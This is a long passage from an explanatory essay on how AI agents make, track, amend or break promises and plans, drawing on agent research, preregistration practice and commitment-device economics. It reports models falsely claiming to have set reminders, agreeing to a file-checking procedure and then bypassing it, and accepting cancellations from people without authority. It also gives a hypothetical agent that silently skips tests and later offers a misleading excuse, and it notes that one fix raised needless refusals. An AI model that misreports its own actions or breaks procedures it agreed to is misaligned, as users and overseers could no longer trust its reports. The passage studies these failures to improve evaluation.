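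A creditor can also release the debtor, which ends the promise without counting as success or failure. In Singh's account, the governing group can do this too. The debtor can cancel only as far as the group's rules allow. In *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, a debtor who cancels before the triggering condition holds ends the promise, while one who cancels afterwards violates it. That seems too lenient where people rely on a promise before the condition holds. Alice, for example, may have stopped looking for a room long before anyone finalised the agenda.

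An agent's plan, unlike a promise, is not owed to anyone. *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a later retrospective by Singh, contrasts an agent's commitment to its own course of action with a commitment to another party. Planning researchers in the 1970s advised agents to commit to as little as possible for as long as possible, which is sensible for a plan because keeping options open harms nobody. An assistant that privately plans to book the Maple room can switch to a better room whenever it finds one, but if it has promised Maple to Alice, it has to ask her first.

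An evaluator needs more labels than "kept" and "broken". *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has separate labels for promises that were released, cancelled or violated. Under its rules, a promise counts as fulfilled only when whoever delegated the job has verified the evidence, and weak evidence of completion doesn't count as proof of a violation.

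### Promises that nothing can carry out

A chatbot that promises a reminder for tomorrow often can't send one, because it runs only when the user writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, study promises to act later that the agent's tools and runtime (the software that decides when the model runs) can't carry out. The agent may lack the tool, as when it offers to email a summary but has no email access. It may not be running at the promised time. Or the promise may depend on someone the agent can't instruct, as in "a colleague will call you back".

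Unlike a forecast or a plan, a promise can fail as soon as the model makes it, because the agent may have no way to keep it. An evaluator can check for this using only the reply and a list of what the agent can do, so software can catch an impossible promise before the user relies on it.

Passing this test doesn't mean that the agent will keep its word. Tang and colleagues therefore also check whether the agent made the tool call that a feasible promise needs, such as scheduling the reminder before ending its turn. Once it has done so, software will execute the promise whatever the model does later. (They check only that a suitable call exists, so a reminder for the wrong day would pass.)

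Researchers wrote or collected 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and tested them in five setups: no tools, basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and the basic tools plus one of a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered every request.

With no tools and no information about the runtime, the small models failed in 45.9% of responses. In 37.2% they made an impossible promise, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done something they hadn't, such as setting a reminder. Ministral 3 failed most often, at 60%, and Qwen3.5 least often, at 35%. The failure rate fell to 14.8% when the models had a scheduler, but only to 28.8% when they had a memory. With a memory, they often said they had saved a preference when they hadn't.

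GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4% of responses without tools. It usually admitted that it couldn't do what the user wanted. The comparison with the small models slightly favours GPT-6.1 Sol, because it judged every model, including itself, and it could reason a little before answering while the small models could not.

The 45.9% figure is probably too high as an estimate for ordinary use. When two people labelled a sample of responses, they agreed with only 69% of the failures that the judge had flagged. Correcting for these false alarms, but not for any failures the judge missed, gives a rate of at least 31.5%. The rate also depends on the mix of requests. Just over half came from templates that the researchers wrote, and these produced failures about twice as often as requests taken from real voice-assistant commands (52% against 26%). Requests to remember something for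 next time failed 82% of the time.

### Three fixes and their cost in refusals

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models. The first added a short paragraph of facts to the prompt, for example that the model runs only when the user sends a message. The second added an instruction card that named the right tools and told the model never to promise a later action it hadn't scheduled. The third used software to check each finished reply and had the model rewrite any that the software flagged.

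| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Instruction card | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

A needless refusal means declining a request that the agent could have carried out. Without tools, the agent could not carry out any of the requests, so no refusal was needless. With a scheduler, the small models refused about 7% of feasible requests, and adding the instruction card more than doubled that rate. Stating the facts had little downside, but it had no benefit once a scheduler was available.

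The comparison overstates the benefit of checking and rewriting, the method that appears to do best, because the same software flagged the replies and graded them. If it wrongly flagged an acceptable reply and then passed the rewrite, that counted as a fixed failure. Rewriting also does more harm in the setup with a memory, where needless refusals rose by five points. Replacing a false promise with an honest answer is an improvement, but it doesn't set the missing reminder, so the user still has to set an alarm.

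### Announcements that researchers put in models' mouths

An agent may gain more by breaking a feasible promise than by keeping it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play six one-round games in groups of three to five. Each model read every player's public announcement, including its own, then privately chose its real action. On average, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

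However, the models didn't choose their announcements. The researchers worked through every possible combination and told each model what it had announced, so the 56.6% is not a rate of broken promises in the sense used here.

Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations. They argue that a model that abandons an assigned announcement would probably abandon its own as well, but this doesn't follow, because a model free to choose might announce only what it was willing to do. It might also announce something generous to lure the others into cooperating, and then defect. The experiment can't show which of these a model would do.

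Some of the assigned announcements were also absurd. In one game, each player chooses an effort level from 0 to 5 and earns

$3 × (the lowest effort in the group) − $2 × (the player's own effort).

If a model has announced 5 and another player has announced 0, the model loses $10 by keeping to 5. It can drop to 0 without losing anything or hurting anyone else.

In other games, breaking an announced plan hurts the other players. Suppose three players with five tokens each announce that they will put everything into a shared pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. If all three do so, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one secretly keeps its five, it ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each. The models broke their announced plans 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, but 38% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense.

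A model that completely ignored its own announcement would depart from it half the time in the three games with two options, and five times out of six in the three games with six options. The average is 66.7% if each game counts equally. GPT-5-mini departed at exactly that rate at every group size, which suggests that its announcements had no effect on its choices. The average across models was lower, at 56.6%, so at least some models gave their announcements some weight, even though the prompt told them to maximise their payout and attached no penalty to departing.

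Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 departures. In that reasoning, most models usually didn't acknowledge breaking a promise and often didn't mention the announcement. Shi and colleagues interpret this as the models pursuing the payoff without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving. They may be right, but the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and the models had little reason to discuss the promises because they hadn't made them.

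### Agreeing to a procedure, then bypassing it

Shin's *The Compliance Gap* (2026) covers promises that models made themselves. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files, which they could read one at a time or all at once with a batch tool. Under the default wording, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions to read the files one at a time, but it never followed that procedure. Neither did the other five models, so the compliance rate was zero across 60 sessions.

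Some of these sessions may not have involved disobedience. Shin gives the default wording as "check these files", which doesn't forbid the batch tool. If that was the whole request, a model that used the tool disobeyed no instruction, but it still broke its promise if it had said it would read every file individually. When the prompt explicitly banned batch reading, four of the six models complied in at least 90% of cases, but Llama 3.3 complied in only 10% and GPT-4o never did.

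Shin then removed the tools that made bypassing easy, in an experiment with 120 sessions and three models. Compliance rose from 0% to 74.7%, reaching 100% for Claude and GPT-4o-mini but only 24% for Llama. The first two could therefore follow the procedure, but because the easy alternative was gone, this is little evidence of whether they had become more likely to keep their word. A reminder may be more practical than removing tools. In another experiment, a single message correcting the model repaired all 30 sessions that used the default wording.

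Batch tools can't be the whole explanation. In a task without them, the models were supposed to find and hide personal information before analysing a file, but they followed that order only 4% of the time. They recorded reasons for their decisions, as instructed, 97% of the time. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards helpful-looking text, such as written reasons, but not careful ordering, which is invisible. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary the training except in a 24-session pilot.

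*The Compliance Gap* has a single author, at a small laboratory. Its 2,031 sessions are spread over twelve experiments, often with only five or ten sessions per condition, and most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025. Sixty failures out of sixty are unlikely to be due to chance, but the results depended so much on the wording that they need replicating with a clear instruction, current models and a separate count of the sessions in which the model explicitly agreed.

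Shin also gave nine people the text of 29 sessions without the tool logs. Most failed to recognise any of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Shin argues mathematically that no reader could reliably detect the gap from text alone. But the proof assumes that whatever the text leaves unexplained about the model's behaviour is independent of the text, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Shin's practical advice to check the log is sound even without the proof.

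### Who may call a promise off

When an agent serves a team, somebody other than the creditor may try to cancel a promise. If a colleague says "don't book Maple", the assistant should not treat this as a newer instruction that replaces Alice's, because the colleague is trying to give up something that belongs to Alice. Wei and colleagues call the power to release an agent from a particular promise "standing". Alice has it, as does anyone she names or the operator's policy authorises. Rank alone doesn't confer it, so a junior colleague she left in charge may have standing when her manager doesn't.

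One study tested six models in 1,080 scripted workplace chats. In each chat, the assistant promised to do something once a condition held, people talked about other things, and in most versions someone then tried to cancel the promise. The models could make two opposite errors. They could carry out a promise after someone with the authority to cancel it had done so, or drop a promise because someone without that authority tried to cancel it. Half of the chats included a policy that only the requester or someone they named could cancel.

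| Model | Dropped although nobody cancelled | Carried out after a valid cancellation | Dropped after an invalid cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 67% → 62% | 18% → 13% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 53% → 43% | 19% → 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 32% → 25% | 61% → 56% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4% → 8% | 64% → 21% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 21% → 49% | 58% → 24% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% → 0% | 28% → 1% |

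(Arrows run from chats without the policy to chats with it. The first column is for chats without it. The last column counts only models that dropped the promise without consulting the creditor. Its figures without the policy leave out cancellations by a manager, because it is unclear whether a manager may cancel when no rule says so.)

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma typically acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few turns later when the agenda was ready. An evaluator who counted only how many promises ended in action would score these bookings as successes. The larger Qwen model acted on cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone, and it dropped the promise in 89% of chats where a colleague directly told it to. Llama mostly dropped promises by forgetting them, since it did so about as often when nobody had cancelled.

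GPT-6.1 Sol's 17% in the first column comes entirely from one flawed task of the six, which called for an announcement without supplying the text. The model reasonably requested the text and never received it.

Most models also obeyed a colleague who revived a promise that Alice had cancelled. Without the policy, five of the six did so in at least two-thirds of chats, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 8%.

The policy helped with invalid cancellations but not with the other error, which seems to come from losing track of what has happened. Reminding the models whom they owed could make their performance worse. When Wei and colleagues kept a note in view saying that the assistant had an open promise to Alice, Gemma carried out cancelled promises 74% of the time, up from 53%, because the note didn't record the cancellation. Adding the cancellation to the note cut the rate to 32%.

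As in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the researchers wrote the promise for the model, but here the model had no reason to break it. The chats were also scripted, and only the creditor answered questions. The results are therefore better evidence about whether models can track a promise than about whether they would keep one that had become inconvenient.

Wei and colleagues also let five of the models keep a ledger in which they recorded each promise, whom it was owed to and any change in its status. With the ledger but not the policy, every model except Llama almost stopped carrying out cancelled promises. But the models also recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of cases, and then acted on them. Combining the ledger with the policy worked better. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of chats correctly with both, compared with 49% with the policy alone and 43% with the ledger alone.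 The other four models also did better with both than with the policy alone, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

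## When dropping a plan is the right decision

An agent is free to change its plans, unlike its promises, and sometimes it should. Counting completed steps, as CivBench does, can't distinguish a sensible change from neglect. Philosophers and AI researchers were studying when an agent should stick to its plans decades before language models existed, and scientists who publish their plans in advance face the same problem in practice.

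### Why agents plan at all

People and machines have limited time to think, so they can't work out the best action afresh at every moment. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) built a theory of intention around that limit, in which plans organise what people do over time and with one another. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for AI agents.

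In one example, someone who has decided to attend a meeting no longer has to weigh everything else she could do that afternoon. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and makes her other plans assuming she will be there. Her colleagues can make the same assumption.

She loses most of these benefits if she reopens the decision every few minutes. But she made the plan without knowing everything that would happen, so she should be able to change it if her child's school calls. A planner should therefore be reluctant to reconsider a plan, but still willing to do so.

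In the 1988 design, a filter discards options that conflict with the agent's current plan. An override lets some of them through for full consideration if they meet conditions that the designer has set. A conflicting option can then lead to four results:

| Does the agent reconsider? | Would full consideration change the plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent changes its plan |
| Yes | No | It keeps the plan but has spent time on the decision |
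| No | No | It keeps the plan and saves the time |
| No | Yes | It keeps a plan that it had reason to change |

A follow-through rate gives full marks to the bottom three rows, including the one where the agent missed a reason to change. (Even that can be the right policy, if the improvement would have been worth less than the time needed to find it.)

Bratman and colleagues also expect plans to be incomplete. Someone who plans to buy a book may leave open how to pay for it. Choosing a credit card at the till fills in the plan without changing it, so an evaluator shouldn't count it as a departure.

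### When to give up a goal

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines when an agent may drop a goal. In the paper's logic, an agent with a persistent goal p believes that p isn't true yet, wants it to become true, and keeps the goal until it believes that p is true or never will be. A version with weaker commitment ties the goal to a reason q, and the agent may also drop the goal once it stops believing q.

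Suppose an assistant is trying to book Alice a flight to Lisbon for a conference. It may stop if it has booked a flight, if every flight is full, or if the conference moves online, but not because the search is tedious.

These conditions concern what the agent believes. If the organisers wrongly announce that the conference has moved online, it is still rational for the assistant to stop searching. An evaluator should therefore judge the decision by what the agent had reason to believe at the time.

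How firmly an agent is committed to a plan depends heavily on the reason it states. "Because Alice has a conference" will still hold after most events, but "because this seems the best use of my time" may no longer hold when another attractive task appears, so an agent that declares only the vaguer reason has committed itself to very little.

A rule that lets an agent drop a goal only when the goal is achieved or impossible can be too rigid if no reason is attached. The agent has to ignore a much better opportunity that comes up along the way.

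### Bold and cautious agents

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) tested how often an agent should reconsider its choice of target. The experiments used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes. New holes keep appearing, so the agent has to decide whether to continue towards its chosen hole or switch to another. A cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, and a bold one reconsidered only when it had finished with its current target. Others reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks.

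Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time deliberating. Cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. Cariani reviews these results in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* and suggests that "stubborn" would be a better word than "bold".

The cost of planning matters too, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a job takes ten one-minute steps, and during each step there is some chance that an outside event makes the whole job pointless. A bold agent plans once and discovers the problem only at the end. A cautious agent plans again before every step, so it notices at once. After a failure, both start another job. The average number of minutes per successful job is then:

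| Policy | 1% chance per step, 30 seconds to plan | 1% chance, 2 minutes to plan | 20% chance, 30 seconds to plan | 20% chance, 2 minutes to plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 12 | 13 | 98 | 112 |
| Cautious | 16 | 32 | 62 | 125 |
| Replan only after an alert | 11 | 13 | 46 | 60 |

In the fast-changing world, the cautious agent does better than the bold one when planning is quick. When planning is slow, the bold agent does better even in that world, because the cautious one spends two-thirds of its time planning.

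The bottom row generously assumes a free and perfectly reliable alert, but it still illustrates Cariani's main objection to reconsidering on a timer, that the decision should depend on what has changed and not just on how much time has passed. An earlier Tileworld study by Pollack and Ringuette used a rule of this kind, in which the agent reconsidered when another hole was worth more than its current target by a set number of points.

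Outside a game, an agent rarely has a score to consult. Comparing the overall value of two options can take almost as much effort as full deliberation, so it would save little. Cariani's own proposal is that an agent should reconsider when an alternative looks much better in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. For example, a coding agent could check whether a colleague has already fixed the bug it is working on.

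The right follow-through rate depends on the task. Completing 95% of planned steps may be good for an agent working in a codebase that nobody else is editing, but in a market where prices change every minute, the same rate may mean the agent is dropping far too few steps.

### What scientists do when they leave their plans

Preregistration is the closest human practice to making an agent declare its plan. Researchers post their hypotheses, sample size and analysis in a public, time-stamped document before they see the data. This makes it harder to pass off a lucky result as a planned one. If a researcher runs ten independent analyses on pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A reader who sees only the significant analysis can't tell that the researcher ran nine others.

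Researchers often depart from preregistered plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* and found that 25 had deviated. Only one of the 25 disclosed every deviation, and nine disclosed none. Undisclosed changes most often concerned the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies).

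Many of these changes may have been harmless. Some researchers told Claesen and colleagues that reviewers had suggested the change, or that the detail had seemed too routine to mention. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited one extra by mistake, and reported it.

The 27 studies were also among the first of their kind and all came from one journal, but later reviews found similar problems. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024) examined 300 studies and found undisclosed deviations, along with plans that often lacked methodological detail. A review of 459 psychology studies, cited in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, found that 52% left out hypotheses they had registered and 57% added new ones. In medicine, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled earlier reviews and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies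 had a discrepancy in their main outcome. That estimate includes disclosed changes and covers only one item of the plan, so it doesn't show that medical researchers follow their plans more closely than psychologists do.

A vague plan makes researchers look more faithful to it than they are. Claesen and colleagues gave a study the benefit of the doubt whenever its plan was too vague to contradict. They cite a review of 20 gambling studies whose reviewers couldn't determine adherence for 41% of the items they scored.

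The accepted remedy is to disclose deviations rather than ban them. Claesen and colleagues point out that sticking to a flawed plan would be bad statistical judgement, and *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) argues that a deviation can make a test either more or less demanding. Agents face the same problem with flawed plans. Liu and colleagues found that agents given a plan with a missing phase often did worse than agents with no plan.

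In *Best Laid Plans*, Willroth and Atherton (2024) offer a standard form for disclosing deviations from a plan. For each deviation, researchers give the original wording, the change, the reason, the timing and the likely effect on a reader's conclusions. The options for timing run from before data collection to after the results are known. A change made after someone has seen the data carries a greater risk of bias, because the data may have prompted it.

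Researchers seem to be judged less harshly when they disclose a deviation from their plan than when they get caught. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 journal editors how a deviation would affect their view of a paper, from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). Deviations that the researchers reported and explained averaged 3.3, and unreported ones discovered in peer review averaged 1.3. But only a fifth of the editors they invited ended up in the sample. Researchers also have some reason to be nervous. In the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 17% of those who had preregistered a study said they had lost credibility over deviations.

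Publishing a plan also does little if nobody compares it with the result. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites a study of 201 preregistered articles in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration in their reports. One trial sent peer reviewers information about a study's registration, but this didn't reduce discrepancies between the registration and the published paper.

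A reasonable change of plan can still mislead readers. In a study of teenage drinking, Vieira and colleagues left out data from 2020 onwards to limit the pandemic's influence. *Declining trends in adolescent alcohol consumption and related harms*, a critical reply, accepts that this looks defensible. But it reports that the team decided on the cut-off after preregistering, that a note in their data file recorded a change in the direction of some results, and that the published article didn't mention this.

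### Telling an amendment from a breach

Three questions can help an evaluator decide whether an agent that left its plan has amended it or breached it:

- **Timing:** Did the agent announce the change before the step fell due?
- **New evidence:** Did it cite evidence that arrived after the declaration?
- **Relevance:** Would the original declaration have named that evidence as a reason to change?

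An agent that drops a plan needs to say so promptly, because other people rely on the plan until they hear otherwise. A prompt announcement also stops the agent from waiting to see how things turn out and then choosing its explanation, much as preregistration stops a researcher from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. The announcement has to reach whoever is relying on the plan, so a remark in the agent's private reasoning isn't enough.

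Dropping a plan should require new evidence, because a plan is meant to settle a decision. If nothing has changed since the agent declared the plan, dropping it just reopens that decision. Demonstrable mistakes, such as a plan to edit a file that doesn't exist, should be an exception.

Relevance is the hardest to judge, because no agent can list every possible surprise in advance. If the plan names its exceptions, the evaluator can read them. Otherwise, the evaluator can use Cohen and Levesque's condition as a guide and check whether the evidence undermines the declared reason for the step. To limit hindsight, the evaluator could show a fresh copy of the model the original plan and a list of events, one real and the others invented, and ask which would justify changing the plan. The model wouldn't be told which event was real.

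Suppose an agent declares on Thursday that it will move a company's customer database to a new version at 6 pm on Friday and run the full set of tests at 7 pm. It says it will postpone the move if the backup fails its check, and the tests if the test server is down. Here are three ways it could depart from that plan:

| What the agent does | Timing | New evidence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpones the move after the backup fails | Pass | Pass | Pass |
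| Skips the tests and says nothing | Fail | None cited | Nothing to judge |
| Skips the tests and later blames an outage that came after they were due | Fail | Pass | Pass |

In the justified change, the backup fails its check at 5:20 pm, and five minutes later the agent tells the manager that it will move the database on Saturday instead. This counts as an amendment even if the failed check turns out to be a false alarm.

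In the silent omission, the agent moves the database on time but never runs the tests and doesn't mention them in its final report. This is a breach even if the log shows that the test server was down at 7 pm. In that case, the evaluator should also record that skipping the tests was unavoidable. But the manager may have let customers back in at 8 pm believing that the tests had passed, and a one-line message would have prevented that.

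In the remaining case, the manager asks about the tests on Monday and the agent replies that the server was down. The outage began at 9 pm, two hours after the tests were due. An evaluator who looked only at the quality of the reason would accept it, because the outage was real, happened after the declaration, and is named in the plan as an exception. Checking when the agent announced the change and when the outage began shows that the reason is an excuse.

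An agent could still game this test by attaching "unless circumstances change" to every step. Such a clause would excuse almost anything, so an evaluator should treat it as naming no exception. The agent could also announce a change a second before each step falls due. The evaluator can prevent this by setting a minimum notice period, based on how long the people relying on the plan would need to make other arrangements.

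Amendments also need their own column in the results. Metaculus still counts a replaced forecast for the days it stood, but the original version of an amended plan does not affect the score. Counting amended steps as completed would reward an agent for constantly rewriting its plan, and counting them as failures would penalise the agent that postponed the move when the backup failed.

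## Commitment devices and contracts built on self-set targets

A notice period stops an agent from changing its plan at the last second but still allows earlier changes. People sometimes want a tighter restriction on themselves. A smoker who plans to quit on Monday may suspect she'll find an excuse by Sunday night, so she gives a friend $100 to keep if she smokes that week. This is a commitment device, an arrangement by which an agent restricts or penalises its own future choices. In the mid-1950s, two economists gave different reasons why a rational person might want one.

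### Binding oneself to influence someone else

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer can say that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller has no reason to believe him.

The buyer can gain by making some of his own options worse. He could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000 in total, so he really would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet, and who would rather sell for $16,000 than lose the sale, has to accept that price.

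The bet works only if the seller learns of it in time and can't undo it. Schelling points out that the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. If the seller has already bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, there will be no sale.

Threats work the same way. A union that threatens a ruinous strike over a few cents an hour would rather not go through with it, so it needs a way to make backing down worse than striking, such as staking its reputation in public. Promises differ because the person who receives one can release the speaker from it, whereas the buyer's bet is useful only because the seller can't cancel it.

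It can also be hard to make a promise that others will believe. Companies benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because without it nobody would lend to them or sign a contract with them. Schelling notes that a contractor with no assets to pay damages may be unable to strike a bargain that a richer one could.

### Guarding against one's own later preferences

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that a person might want to bind their own future choices even when nobody else is involved. Depending on how they discount the future, someone who makes the best possible plan today may not want to follow it tomorrow, even if everything turns out as expected.

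Take someone who gives full weight to today and half weight to every later day. A chore would cost her 6 units of effort on Monday and bring a benefit worth 10 on Tuesday. On Sunday, both are in the future, so the chore is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2,

and she plans to do it. On Monday the effort counts in full, and the chore is worth

0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1,

so she puts it off. She hasn't learned anything new. The effort simply weighs more now that it is due.

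Strotz proved that, in his model, this conflict is absent only if the weight on an event d days away has the form kᵈ, so each extra day of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion. With k = 0.9, the chore is worth 8.1 − 5.4 = 2.7 on Sunday and 9 − 6 = 3 on Monday. Sunday's value is always nine-tenths of Monday's, so the person makes the same judgment on both days about whether the chore is worth doing and doesn't need a commitment device.

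The person who reverses her decision could arrange on Sunday to pay a fine on Monday if she skips the chore. Any fine above 1 unit is enough to make her do the chore, so she never pays it. Strotz's other strategy is to plan only what she will actually do, which here means leaving the chore out.

He thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often. He explained it by their uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities, which makes it valuable to keep options open. An evaluator should let agents amend their plans for the same reason.

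### Removing an option or adding a cost

A hard device removes an option, and a soft one leaves the option available but adds a cost. A bank account that blocks withdrawals until December is hard. The smoker's $100 is soft, because she can still smoke if she is willing to lose the money. Claude's stop order in Alpha Arena was hard, since Claude couldn't move it. (Other writers draw the line elsewhere. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Devices*, call a device hard if it has real costs and soft if its costs are only psychological, so they would call the smoker's deposit hard.)

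A hard device works even on someone who doesn't care about fines, but it also holds when there is a good reason to break the plan. A soft device allows for emergencies, but it works only if the fine is the right size. If the person with the chore sets her fine at half a unit, she will still skip the chore and end up half a unit worse off than if she had made no commitment.

### What happens when people bind themselves

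A 2002 paper by Ariely and Wertenbroch about people who set their own deadlines can no longer be used as evidence, though its experiment was the best known on the subject for two decades. The journal withdrew it on 2 September 2026 after a failed replication and a close examination of its data, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*.

In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) examined the data from Ariely and Wertenbroch's proofreading experiment. In one group, 18 of the 20 participants had made exactly the same number of corrections as another participant on each of three texts. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they found 13 final grades in the same paper's classroom study that didn't match the marks behind them, and 12 of the differences favoured the paper's hypothesis. They concluded that someone had tampered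 with the data. Wertenbroch, who says he never had the data, accepts that much or all of it is false. Ariely has said that the data can't be trusted and that he isn't sure how this happened.

The replication is therefore the better source. In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) gave 124 people three weeks to find errors in three texts. Participants earned 20 cents per error and lost $2 for each day a text was late. One group could set its own deadlines, another had evenly spaced ones, and a third had only a final deadline.

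About nine in ten of the people who could set deadlines chose binding ones, which fell on average 11.6, 7.8 and 4.2 days before the final date. But the three groups didn't differ detectably in errors found, days late or money earned. Many people never finished, and even the group that submitted the most texts handed in only 52% of them.

This result is weaker evidence against deadlines than it looks. Hyndman and Bisin based their sample size on the original data, which showed an implausibly large effect. With about 40 people per group, they could reliably detect only differences of at least roughly 0.6 standard deviations, so self-set deadlines may still help or harm a little. They also describe an experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham in which people earned $95 for logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. Over 60% of those with only the final deadline finished, compared with about 40%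 of those who also had weekly deadlines. However, the researchers set the weekly deadlines, not the participants.

The evidence on savings is more encouraging. In a Philippine study published in 2006, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered bank clients an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a goal they had chosen, and 28% opened one. After a year, the bank savings of all clients offered the account, including those who declined, had grown by about 80% relative to a control group.

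In a study published in 2010, Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested a commitment device on Filipino smokers. Smokers who accepted the offer paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who failed lost the whole deposit to charity. Only 11% of smokers accepted, but everyone offered the account, taken as a group, was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, about 27% of them quit because of it.

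### People who choose the wrong contract

A commitment device can harm the people who choose it. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2020) let savers in the Philippines choose both their instalment plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Average savings rose a lot, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. One explanation she suggests is that they had chosen penalties that were too small.

The chore example shows how this could happen to someone who knows she has a problem but underestimates it. She expects to give Tuesday's benefit 55% of its full weight on Monday. The chore would then be worth 5.5 − 6 = −0.5, so she thinks a fine of 0.75 will be enough. In fact she gives the benefit only half weight, so the chore is worth 5 − 6 = −1, and she skips it and pays the fine. Someone with no insight into her problem would not have set a fine, and someone with complete insight would have set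 a larger one or none at all.

Demand for commitment may not indicate a wish for self-control. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 people contracts that penalised them for missing a target number of gym visits and had no financial upside. Many accepted, and they exercised more. But about half of those who accepted a contract for going more often also accepted one for going less often, though someone who struggles to get to the gym has no obvious reason to want a penalty for going too much.

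Carrera and colleagues conclude that people's choices to accept the contracts partly reflected noise and mistaken beliefs. Those who accepted were hardly more likely to have inconsistent preferences, and telling people about the problem reduced demand for the contracts. The researchers estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off overall and that paying for each visit would have produced the same extra exercise more efficiently.

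Wertenbroch cites the savings and smoking experiments, among others, to argue that the demand for commitment has held up across many settings, even though his own paper has not. The finding that nine in ten people set themselves deadlines supports him on the narrow point that people will accept restrictions. The gym experiment is a good reason not to infer that people need them.

### Paying for a target that the agent chooses

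Another weakness of penalizing people for missing their own targets is that they can set the targets low. If an agent loses points only when it delivers less than it declared, its safest declaration is zero.

Soviet planners had a version of this problem because factories received bonuses for meeting targets, which gave managers a reason to persuade their superiors that little was possible. In 1971 the planners began to let each factory raise or lower its own target, and made the bonus depend on the target as well as the output. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) explains why managers could then earn more by setting honest targets.

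Leaving out a fixed amount that doesn't affect the decision, a factory that declares a target t and produces y receives

βt + α(y − t) if it meets or beats the target,

βt − γ(t − y) if it falls short,

with α below β and β below γ. Each declared unit earns β. Each unit above the target earns only α, and each missing unit costs γ.

The same contract could apply to an AI agent that translates documents. With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 4, an agent that knows it will deliver 10 pages can earn the following:

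| Pages declared | Payment for the declaration | Adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 4 extra pages at 1 each: +4 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | None | 20 |
| 14 | 28 | 4 missing pages at 4 each: −16 | 12 |

An agent gives up 1 point for each page it completes but didn't declare, because undeclared pages earn 1 point instead of 2. It has a net loss of 2 points for each page it declares but doesn't complete, because it earns 2 points for declaring the page and loses 4 when the page is missing. These incentives require β to lie between α and γ. If β were below α, the agent would do best by declaring nothing and earning the higher rate on every page, and if β were above γ, it would do best by declaring as many pages as the rules allowed.

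### A quantile score in disguise

Agents rarely know exactly how much they will deliver. Let F be the chance that the agent falls short of its declared target. Declaring one more page gains β − α if the agent would have delivered that page anyway, and loses γ − β if it wouldn't. The agent should keep raising its target until the two balance:

(1 − F)(β − α) = F(γ − β), so F = (β − α)/(γ − α).

With rates of 1, 2 and 4, F is one third, so the best target is the number of pages the agent has a one-in-three chance of missing. If it is equally likely to deliver any amount from 4 to 16 pages, it should declare 8, which earns 16 points on average, compared with 15.5 for declaring the mean of 10.

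The contract is closely related to the quantile loss for declared durations. In both cases of the formula, the payment equals

βy − (γ − α) × (the quantile loss of t, with τ = (β − α)/(γ − α)).

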